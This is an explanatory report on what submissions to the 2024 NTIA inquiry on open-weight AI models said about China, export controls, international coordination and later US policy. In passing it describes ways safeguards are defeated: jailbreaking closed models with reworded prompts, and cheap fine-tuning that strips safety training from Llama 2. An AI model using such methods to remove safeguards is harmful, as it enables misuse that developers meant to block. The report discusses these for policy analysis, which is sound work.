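# What submissions to the 2024 US inquiry on open-weight AI models said about China and international coordination

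## The inquiry, its questions about other countries, and the report it produced

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. By early 2024 Meta, Google, Mistral and others had released models this way, while OpenAI and some other developers had not released the weights of their strongest systems. That February the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what the government should do about such releases, including whether to restrict them. It received 332 written comments, or submissions. In several of the best-known submissions, commenters disagreed over whether American limits would help Chinese competitors and whether American releases were already helping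 them. Some also asked how any rule on releases could work if other countries ignored it.

### Weights, releases and APIs

A model uses a very large set of numerical parameters, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training on huge numbers of examples sets the values of the weights. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and offers access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor and filter those requests and answers, and can close a customer's account.

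NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry, explains that publishing the weights gives all of this up. A user can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, at far less cost than building one. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards. The user can run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but nobody can recall the existing copies, and people can pass those on by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Very large or heavily used models are somewhat easier to restrict because they tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can receive legal demands. Those demands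 are of little use against a data center outside the reach of American law.

Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through the API, though the developer can respond. It is therefore useful to compare what an open release makes possible with what people could do anyway. The difference is called marginal risk. Suppose an open-weight model will write a convincing phishing email. The release adds almost no risk if a closed chatbot will write the same email after a little rewording of the prompt and templates are easy to find online, but it adds a lot if the chatbot reliably refuses and no other source is nearly as good.

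NTIA also counted only the risk that a future release would add beyond that of the open weights already in circulation. By this measure, the marginal risk of an American open model shrinks as other countries publish better ones, though the agency did not spell this out.

The inquiry formally covered only open-weight models that counted as "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping a non-expert build a biological weapon and finding and exploiting software flaws. The size threshold was already becoming less useful by the time the report came out. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below it but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

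### What the government asked

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. It required the secretary to work through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The topics included the removal of safeguards, the benefits to research, and "potential voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing the risks. The list made no other reference to the rest of the world.

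NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024. The notice, titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, set a deadline of 27 March and contained nine numbered questions, nearly all with sub-questions. Six of the sub-questions gave commenters a chance to write about China or about coordination, meaning any arrangement by which several countries align their rules.

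| Question | What NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 2(d) | How state or non-state actors could use widely available weights to create or worsen security risks, and how those risks compare with the risks of closed models and other software |
| 2(e) | What risks could follow from differences between jurisdictions in access to widely available models |
| 3(d) | How the diffusion of open-weight models (their spread to other users and countries) could support US national security, and how it could help or harm human rights at home and abroad |
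| 7(a) | Which security, legal or other measures could reliably prevent weights from becoming widely available, or limit their end use |
| 7(g) | What the US should prioritize in working with other countries, and which countries are most important to work with |
| 7(h) | Which insights from other countries or other "societal systems" are most useful |

NTIA did not name a foreign country in any of these questions. It referred to "state or non-state actors" and "other countries", and its background section made one foreign-policy argument, that open models give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist authoritarian regimes. It did not ask whether the United States should seek an agreement with China, or what it should do if a rival declined to match an American limit. Commenters could have raised both issues under question 7(g), for example by answering that China was the most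 important country to work with, but the wording did not prompt them to. The lack of any mention of an agreement with China in a submission is therefore weak evidence that the commenter opposed one.

Six days before comments were due, the head of the agency asked about other countries more directly. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Davidson (2024) asked how "foreign adversaries" might use open-weight models to worsen security risks, and how those risks compared with the ones from closed models. He also asked for views on the "international implications." Most organizations that planned to comment had presumably done much of their drafting by then.

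### What NTIA concluded about rivals and allies

The report came out on 30 July 2024. Its discussion of geopolitics uses the term "countries of concern", which the government applies to states it treats as security rivals, and names China only in the endnotes.

NTIA observed that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere. A developer in a country of concern could therefore use an American model instead of spending the time and money to build one. The developer could put the savings into products and marketing, and a government that would have subsidized training could spend the money on talent or other technologies. Developers could also learn from the model's architecture and training methods. The agency supported this point by citing the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on Chinese labs' use of Meta's designs.

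The argument about military use was similar. Open-weight models are cheap and can run where network connections are poor, which suits them to work such as target recognition, signal detection and drone swarm control. Because the models run locally, their American developers cannot tell when a foreign military is using them or for what.

This matters for US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to certain countries in order to slow their training of powerful models. A lab that downloads finished weights doesn't have to train the model, so it has much less need for those chips. The controls would still have some effect, because running a model also takes computing power. NTIA noted in an endnote that the amount of computing power saved depends on how much the user runs the model.

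NTIA's other worry was a divided internet. If one country bans open weights while others keep publishing them, the first country has to block its citizens from foreign websites that host the files. The agency had in mind restrictions by other governments while the United States stays open, but a unilateral American restriction would face the same problem. NTIA also thought that stricter jurisdictions might set the terms of AI regulation, because governments writing new rules tend to copy existing ones.

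The agency said one benefit was that foreign governments and companies with free access to good American models might not build their own, which would spread an American technology ecosystem and give the United States more say over global norms. Developing countries might also rely less on models from countries of concern. The agency expected openness to strengthen ties with governments that favored it, and listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models. It was less sure that applications built on American weights would uphold democratic values, which it called "not a given".

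The main risk and the main benefit both come from foreign developers saving money by building on American models. NTIA counted this as help to a rival's technology base when the developer is in Beijing, and as American influence when the developer is in Manila. A public release reaches both developers, so a policy on releases has to accept both effects or give up both. The agency did not claim to know whether the risk or the benefit is larger. It described the extent to which American open models support a country of concern's AI development as "unknown", and said the answer depended on the country and on how much it could do by itself.

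That uncertainty shaped the recommendation. NTIA weighed three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction could have meant a prohibition, export controls on weights, licensing, or a staged release that gradually widens access. NTIA said restriction might limit what countries of concern could build, but could also drive investment and talent to more permissive places and strengthen competitors. Meta had given a similar warning, that others would fill the vacuum. And if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

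In announcing the report, NTIA (2024) said the government should build up its ability to watch for risks but "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights in the largest systems. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed, possibly by restricting access. They would track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it, because a restriction has to come before the capability is out. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks, so the recommendation depended on capacity the government still had to build.

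NTIA wrote that the effectiveness of restrictions "depends in significant part on international alignment", and that the effects of AI do not stop at borders. It proposed working with allies and "like-minded" states on compatible standards, and promoting American open models to third countries. It also called for engagement with "a broad spectrum of international partners and fora", which could include almost anyone. But whether a restriction worked would depend on the alignment of countries able to build comparable models, and NTIA offered no plan for coordinating with one that is also a rival.

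### What became of the policy

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct. A new order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, followed within days. It directed officials to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new policy, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. The revocation removed the presidential mandate behind NTIA's work, but there was no rule on releases to repeal because NTIA's report had placed no duties on developers.

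The AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved closer to promoting openness, the option NTIA had passed over. According to The Jerusalem Post, the plan called on developers to make open-source and open-weight models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. It also had the Commerce Department study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. This reflected a concern about what Chinese models might contain, whereas NTIA had worried mostly about China downloading American ones.

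In 2026 the administration took up the testing of advanced models, and open weights were again treated separately. An executive order in early June encouraged developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). While officials worked out the details, American technology companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. According to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026), the companies argued that such limits would drive more users to Chinese systems. Industry had made much the same case to NTIA two years before.

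On 4 August the White House showed leading companies its testing framework, which did not cover American open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the document, so its terms are known only from people briefed on them. China's state news agency, Xinhua, cited such people in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) as saying that the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities and that submission is voluntary. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cited sources as saying that the framework could later extend to open models, so the option to restrict them remains open, roughly as NTIA had left it.

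The government has been more active toward China, though it has not so far banned Chinese open-weight models. An April 2026 memo from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out measures against Chinese developers' unauthorized extraction of capabilities from American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Such extraction can be done through a closed model's API, which some commenters in 2024 had recommended as the safer form of access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, Washington had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and was relying on procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors.

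## Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the claim that US limits would help China

Several commenters who opposed restrictions told NTIA that limiting American releases would mostly benefit foreign competitors. Meta argued this at length. It had a commercial stake in the outcome, having released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a license that let most businesses download and use the model's weights for free but banned certain uses. Meta's 48-page submission follows the order of NTIA's questions, so its argument about other countries is spread across several answers.

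### How the vacuum argument works

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Other countries already have strong AI models, partly because they want to be independent of the United States.
2. Developers build on good models that they can get freely, so an open release can become the base for other people's products.
3. The country that supplies the base gains influence over technical standards and over the values built into AI systems.
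4. If the United States stops its companies from releasing weights and other countries do not, foreign models will become the base instead.

NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe. Meta answered that the worst outcome would be for the United States to restrict open models while other jurisdictions continued to support them. It said a restriction would "leave a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill".

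Meta had good evidence that free software can become a standard. In 2016 it released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models. By Meta's count, more than 2,400 people have since contributed to PyTorch and developers have built over 150,000 projects with it. But a lab in Beijing can use PyTorch without adopting any American view about censorship or privacy. Meta argued that models reflect values in a way that tools may not, because training data and later adjustments, known as fine-tuning, affect a model's answers. It said American models would reflect American values and be free of censorship added by fine-tuning. It quoted Freedom House, a US group that monitors political rights, on authoritarian governments building models that "embed censorship".

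Meta acknowledged elsewhere in the submission, however, that a skilled developer could remove an open model's guardrails or make it more biased. A government that wanted a censored chatbot could therefore build one from Llama, and the model would keep American values only if the people adapting it wanted it to.

The desire for independence also weakens the argument, because a country that builds its own models to avoid relying on the United States will probably keep doing so however many American weights are free to download. Open American models could still attract developers in countries without that goal, and Meta reported enthusiasm for open models from the United Nations and from governments in the Global South.

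Meta wrote only briefly about the possibility that rivals would use American weights. It thought hostile states would probably use open models, just as they would use closed ones through an API. It also said closed developers can lose their secrets, and cited the arrest in California that month of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta did not estimate how much a rival would gain from free American weights, or compare that gain with the harm if US limits left a vacuum.

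### The rival models Meta cited

Meta attached two footnotes to its statement that other jurisdictions were investing in open models. One lists four foreign systems.

| Model | Developer | Developer's claim, as Meta reported it | Weights public in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | Tencent, China | More capable than GPT-3 and Llama 2 on some benchmarks | Apparently not |
| Ernie 4.0 | Baidu, China | More capable than GPT-4 | Apparently not |
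| Qwen-VL-Max | Alibaba, China | Better than GPT-4V, which also handles images, on some benchmarks | Apparently not, though Alibaba had released other Qwen models |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | One of the world's three best language models, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 | Yes |

The performance claims all came from the developers, as Meta's wording made clear, and developers can choose tests on which their models do well. Some of the comparisons were also undemanding, such as those with GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Meta's summary of Ernie 4.0 made a stronger claim than the headline of the Reuters story it cited, which described a version "to rival GPT-4".

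The bigger problem is that three of the four models seem to have been closed. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba offered them as products or through APIs, and Meta itself described only the Qwen family and Falcon as "open source". A closed Chinese model such as Ernie 4.0 might take customers from OpenAI, but developers who lost access to new Llama models could not download and adapt it instead. The most capable replacement on the list was Falcon, which came from Abu Dhabi.

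Meta's submission also named Falcon, Mistral and Vicuna as evidence that open models around the world were catching up with closed ones. Mistral is French, and a team drawn mostly from American universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama model. In March 2024, then, Meta had better evidence that friendly countries would fill a gap left by US limits than that China would.

Meta's evidence that open models were catching up was also weak. Meta pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but Llama 2 came out three years after GPT-3, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in between. That comparison is just as consistent with open models staying a few years behind.

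Meta's second footnote cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, and notes that one of the initiative's stated aims was to make AI technology available "under open-source terms". Chinese companies later released powerful systems openly, so the initiative proved a better guide than the list of models, although a diplomatic statement is weak evidence of what companies will do with expensive models.

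### Huawei and the encryption controls

Meta also drew on two earlier episodes in which, it argued, American restrictions had backfired.

One example involved Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. After the United States restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still take part alongside its engineers in the technical committees writing the standards for 5G mobile networks. Some held back until the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Meta said that this had "facilitated market dominance by Huawei".

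The passage Meta quoted describes uncertainty and reduced American participation. It does not mention market share, and Huawei was already the world's largest supplier of telecoms network equipment before 2019. Open-weight models also have no equivalent of a 5G committee. A model becomes standard when many developers choose it, so the United States would lose influence gradually as users moved to other models. The episode does support the narrower point that an unclear rule can deter more activity than the government intended. A vague limit on releasing weights could do the same.

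The encryption comparison is closer. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, including the kind in early web browsers, and later rolled back many of the limits. Meta mentioned this briefly, but Castro (2024) gave a fuller account on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free software that encrypted messages more strongly than the export rules allowed. The government investigated him but eventually dropped the case. Castro concluded that the controls were impractical, because criminals could get the software anyway, and counterproductive, because they kept strong encryption out of American products.

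People can copy model weights across borders as easily as they copied PGP, but weights are much harder to make. One programmer could write PGP, while training GPT-4 cost about $100 million according to NTIA, and Meta cited estimates that the next generation of models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. Only a few organizations can spend that much, so a limit on weights could work as long as all of them kept their best models closed. Once one of them publishes a comparable model, the government is back in the position it was in with PGP. The strength of the encryption analogy therefore depends on what foreign labs release, and it was weaker in March 2024 than it is now.

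### The Center for Data Innovation, R Street and Andreessen Horowitz

Castro was more direct about China than Meta, which mostly wrote of "other countries" and put its Chinese examples in footnotes. If the United States restricted open models, he wrote, "other nations, including China, would fill that void". He wrote that American companies that wanted to work on open models might move abroad, and the government would then have less influence over the leading open models and less oversight of their risks. He added that American policymakers could do little about models that foreign developers chose to release.

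Castro also argued that the United States should oppose restrictions on moving weights across borders. The country has long supported the free flow of data, and he considered weights a form of data. He said such restrictions could shut American companies out of foreign markets, and that some governments might use them to limit speech. A free flow of weights would also give Chinese developers access to American models. Castro did not address whether that was a drawback, although his submission treated China as the main competitor.

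The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked NTIA to let open-source AI develop "without arbitrary limitations on their capabilities". The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a set of short summaries of the filings, reports that R Street thought such limits could make the United States lose competitive advantage. R Street also signed a joint filing by Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others that called for caution over export controls.

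The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) filed under its legal name, AH Capital Management. According to the Open Source Initiative, it told NTIA to be wary of general claims that open models are dangerous, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. In passages quoted in NTIA's report, a16z also argued that open models let in developers who would otherwise depend on a few "gatekeeper companies", and warned that heavy reliance on a few closed models creates systemic risk because a single compromised model could affect many users at once.

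None of this concerns China. Searches did not find the full text of the filing, so it is unknown whether a16z made the vacuum argument to NTIA. People at the firm have since said much about Chinese open models, but those statements are not evidence of what it filed in March 2024.

### What Meta wanted from other countries

The vacuum argument is an objection to unilateral restrictions. If every country able to train a leading model limited releases, nobody would be left to fill the gap. Meta neither discussed a shared limit nor explained why one was unrealistic.

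Instead, Meta asked for coordination on how to test models. It wanted a formal agreement between the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced models, and its counterparts abroad, so that they would develop common standards and not duplicate each other's work. It also supported the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, on putting the code into practice. It said governments should build consensus before turning to "hard law", and criticized the European Union for trying to "regulate first and understand later". But it supported US federal legislation, as long as this set common standards within the country.

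Other recommendations were about promoting American industry. Meta wanted open source to be "a central tenet" of US foreign and trade policy, and American diplomats to press other countries to align with American standards and values. It also wanted protection from foreign governments that might discriminate against American companies or demand access to their models. Countries would coordinate on American terms, and each developer would still decide what to release.

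China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but Meta also praised two documents that China had supported. One was the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The other was a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States was the resolution's lead sponsor, and China was one of its many co-sponsors.

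Neither the declaration nor the resolution is binding or sets rules for releasing weights, so China's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept such rules. It does show that the US and China could agree on general language about AI safety. Meta cited the declaration as a basis for building alignment and the resolution as a step toward global standards, but did not mention that China had backed both. This was a missed opportunity, since Meta's submission was so concerned with what other countries would do.

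### Chinese open-weight models since 2024

Meta and Castro predicted that if the United States restricted open models, others would take its place. The US government imposed no general limit on open releases, and Chinese models still took the lead among open-weight systems.

In January 2025, ten months after the submissions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a 2026 opinion piece, calls the release "a strategic shock". It also reports that GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anjney Midha, an a16z partner, told a business conference in October 2025 that China dominated open-source AI. Midha thought Western companies could recover with government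 support and new open releases from American labs.

The most striking adoption figures come from a16z, which published them in 2026 as part of a case for American investment in open models:

- Alibaba's Qwen family passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, making it the most widely adopted family of open models.
- Open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025.
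- Among developers building with open-source tools, 80% were using Chinese ones.

These figures come from an investor, and each has limits. Anyone can check the download figure on Hugging Face's counter, but one person or automated system can download many models many times. The usage figure comes from a study that a16z conducted with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. The study covers only OpenRouter's traffic, which leaves out most use of ChatGPT and any model running on private hardware. The 30% is a peak, not an average, and the 80% covers only developers who had already chosen open tools. The figures support the claim that Chinese models lead among open ones. They do not show that China leads in AI overall, and a16z itself acknowledged that American closed systems may lead the world.

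Part of the vacuum argument has held up well. Foreign companies released strong models, and many developers adopted them regardless of where they came from. Meta was right about this, even though its own list of rivals at the time gave little reason to expect it of China.

The claim that staying open would keep the United States ahead has proved much less accurate. American companies were free to publish their weights throughout this period, yet China took the lead. Something other than regulation must explain much of the change, and one factor is probably that many American developers chose to keep their best models closed. Meta itself had written that releasing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all" given the cost of training it. When a company withholds its weights, it leaves the same gap for foreign competitors as a government ban would. American releases may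 even have sped up China's rise, since some Chinese labs had learned from Llama's design.

None of this shows that a restriction would have been harmless. It might have made the Chinese lead come sooner or grow larger, and there is no way to check. The figures also don't show whether supplying the base model brings influence over values or standards. For example, when a developer fine-tunes Qwen to sort invoices, it is hard to see what China gains beyond the adoption of its product.

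The rise of Chinese models has also reduced the marginal risk of American ones, so a limit on American releases alone would achieve less now than in March 2024, while still leaving developers who want an open model with fewer American choices. The vacuum argument is stronger here than when Meta made it.

Industry returned to the claim that US limits would help China in the summer of 2026, in an open letter against "premature restrictions". *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, a post by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, says the letter began with 25 companies and grew to more than 200, including OpenAI and Google. The text that Microsoft (2026) published ends by saying that the United States "should lead" in building open-weight AI. The Washington Examiner's *America can’t afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026) warned that if China controlled open source,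 it would dominate "sovereign AI", systems that governments run for themselves.

In 2024 Meta argued against restrictions because the United States was ahead and could lose its position. Two years later, opponents of restrictions could reach the same conclusion by pointing to China's lead among open models. Whether a restriction makes sense therefore depends on how much it would reduce the harm from open models and how many users it would send to foreign ones, rather than on which country is ahead.

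## OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers on the spread of capability to China

Meta and Castro wrote mainly about what the United States would lose by restricting open models. OpenAI and several security researchers wrote more about what China and other rivals could gain from American releases and how long the United States could keep an advanced capability to itself.

Searches found no submission from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so its position in the inquiry is unknown. NTIA cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments from September 2023, but Anthropic did not write it for the inquiry.

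### The hackers OpenAI cut off

OpenAI had released models both openly and through an API. It published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, watched for misuse, found little, and then released the full weights. It offered GPT-3 only through an API, partly to earn money and partly because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses. OpenAI (2024) said in its submission that the best American ecosystem would include both approaches. Its main security example supported release through an API, which is also how OpenAI sells its models.

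OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to find state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had shut them out. It told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes five groups, two of them Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code, and produced text that was probably for phishing. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, looked up public information about intelligence agencies, and asked how to hide a program running on a computer. The other three had links to Iran, North Korea and Russia.

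OpenAI said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the two companies had "not identified significant attacks" involving the models. The case is good evidence that the developer of a closed model can catch some misuse, but much weaker evidence that keeping the weights closed prevented serious harm. Nobody outside the hacking groups knows how many malicious users OpenAI missed.

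NTIA noted in the *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of its final report that the hackers had chosen closed models, which suggests that adversaries may use them even when open ones are available. Llama 2 had been free to download for about seven months when OpenAI announced the bans. The hackers presumably thought GPT-4 was better or easier to use, and accepted the risk of getting caught.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's point, which was about what a developer can do once it finds an abuser. The reply also depends on closed models being clearly better. As open models improve, a hacker gives up less by running one in private. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banning a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. It also says OpenAI was increasingly finding hostile users who seemed to work with several models,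 and closing an account ends access to only one of them.

### Buying time for defenses

OpenAI expected advanced capabilities to "eventually proliferate widely" even if developers kept their weights closed, because algorithms were improving and spreading and more people, including in countries of concern, were getting access to computing power. On this view, withholding weights delays the spread, and the value of the delay depends on what others do with the time.

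OpenAI wanted governments and companies to use it to make society harder to attack. Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to new models and use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies could get better at spotting outbreaks. If tests showed that a model posed severe risks, the developer could warn the people responsible for these defenses before releasing it widely. Security researchers already do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it.

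OpenAI also said developers should test any model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, whether or not they plan to release the weights. Tests of an open model should cover how a malicious user could modify it, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models because testing could take up a large share of a small developer's budget. The threshold was high enough that GPT-4, which cost around $100 million to train, might have fallen below it.

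OpenAI said its most capable current models were not especially risky, and that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether or when AI would pose catastrophic risks. It proposed neither a ban on open releases nor a treaty. It said little about international matters except that other countries, as well as the United States, could invest in defenses.

A big advantage of defenses over a limit on releases is that many of them work without China's agreement. A power company that has fixed its software is safer from attackers whether they use a Chinese or an American model. DNA screening depends more on other countries, since an attacker could order from a supplier in a country that does not require it. OpenAI did not discuss how to get other countries to screen.

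### Running, fine-tuning and copying

*Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), submitted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave the fullest account of how an American release could help China. It described three kinds of help, each of which saves a rival something different.

A lab that runs downloaded weights avoids the cost of training the model. Meta needed about 1.7 million hours of work by A100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, according to the 2023 paper in which Touvron and colleagues introduced the model. The A100 is an Nvidia chip that the United States restricted for sale to China in 2022. A lab with 1,000 of them would have needed about 72 days to do the same training, while downloading the finished file takes a few hours.

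The user still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for every token it handles. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so a user would have to put about 6 trillion tokens through the model to use as much computation as training did. At a billion tokens a day, that would take about 16 years. Chips tend to work less efficiently when answering users than when training, so the real difference is smaller, but still large. This supports Withers's claim that open weights "effectively circumvent" the chip controls, though a lab that wants a better model than the one it downloads still has to train it.

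Fine-tuning lets a rival change what the model will do, and it can be very cheap. NTIA cited an experiment by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Withers was more concerned about states adding abilities. He thought AI was not yet much use for advanced hacking, partly because the most relevant training data, such as working exploits and notes on how people developed them, was rarely public. An intelligence agency may have plenty of it, so he wanted the US government to check regularly whether adversaries held private data that could make a leading model dangerous.

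The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The example does not involve China, and the Center did not say that anyone meant harm, but it shows how quickly a developer can lose control over what a model is trained on.

**Copying the method** saves research. Withers wrote that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. Copied methods may help for longer than copied weights, since better models soon replace any given set of weights, while a good design remains useful. Chip controls still have some effect, because the copier has to do its own training run. Limiting the release of weights would do less to prevent this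 kind of copying. Anyone with the weights can see a model's architecture, but developers also publish their methods in papers, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

Neither Withers nor NTIA, which relied on this submission for the point, established how far behind those labs would have been without Llama.

Withers wrote that as long as the United States was ahead, it might encourage the release of models close to or slightly better than China's, and discourage the release of the most advanced ones. He pointed out that rivals who can get American models may put less effort into their own, and that cutting them off could push them to catch up.

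The idea is clever but hard to carry out. Officials would have to know how good China's best models were at any given time, and an overestimate would lead to a release that nobody could take back. Withers's approach would also permit far more now than it did in March 2024. Chinese models now lead among open ones, so an American company could publish a very capable model without going far beyond what Chinese developers already have.

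### How long the gap would last

Any plan to withhold weights depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. NTIA had asked commenters to estimate this, and its report collects several answers:

- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, put the gap at about a year and a half, based on benchmark scores.
- Unlearn.AI, a health technology company, thought that open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's.
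- Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten.

Meta said that no general estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones was possible. Stability AI's figures support that caution. Its 28-month figure runs from GPT-2 to the open model GPT-J, but OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights, so GPT-2 was not a closed model. The shorter figures measured how long open models took to match GPT-3.5, which by then was no longer OpenAI's best model.

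Withers expected the gap to grow because training costs were climbing, leading labs had stopped describing their methods, and good public text was running short. The leading labs were also selling faster and cheaper versions of their models, which competed with open models on price. He pointed to Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but kept Mistral Large closed.

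According to the R Street Institute, an open Chinese model had nearly caught up with leading American ones by mid-2026, which counts against this forecast. However, Withers said only that these pressures "may" widen the gap, and they did persuade some developers to keep their best models closed. He seems to have underestimated how many well-funded Chinese companies would keep publishing theirs.

### RAND and the Center for AI Policy on control

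NTIA quotes RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, as saying that attempts to control open models should consider "which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models". RAND also said that coordination with foreign partners would be critical. NTIA's quotation ends partway through RAND's explanation.

If nobody abroad can build an equal model, the United States can limit the capability by itself. If only French and Emirati developers can, it needs the agreement of two friendly governments. If Chinese developers can, a limit works only with China's cooperation, or only until one of those developers publishes an equal model. According to Withers, leading Chinese labs could already match Meta's Llama models in March 2024, so a limit at that level would have depended on China even then. Withers thought the United States still led in the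 strongest models, where a limit could have held for a while without China's help. RAND's advice to work with partners is still sound, but China's cooperation matters most.

RAND also recommended "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model without handing over its weights, usually through an API. It thought this offered many of the benefits of an open release with less risk. It acknowledged to NTIA that public weights could help safety research and make the market more competitive.

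The Center for AI Policy wanted a firmer limit. In the summary of its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), it said the government should get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The summary does not discuss what would happen if a foreign developer released an equally risky model.

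That is a serious omission for such a proposal. The group's estimate of a year and a half covers open models from any country. If Chinese labs could already match Llama and chose to publish, an American limit might not have kept a new capability out of circulation for much more than a year and a half. The delay would be useful only if someone used it to prepare, so OpenAI's point about defenses applies here too.

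### ChatBIT

The clearest public case of the Chinese military using an American open model emerged in late 2024, when Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) quotes the report and discusses how much the case matters.

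The think tank argued that if Meta kept publishing ever more powerful models, China could jump to the front "overnight". It was not very worried about ChatBIT itself, because the model was weak and Chinese developers already had better ones, such as DeepSeek-V2.5, which matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks.

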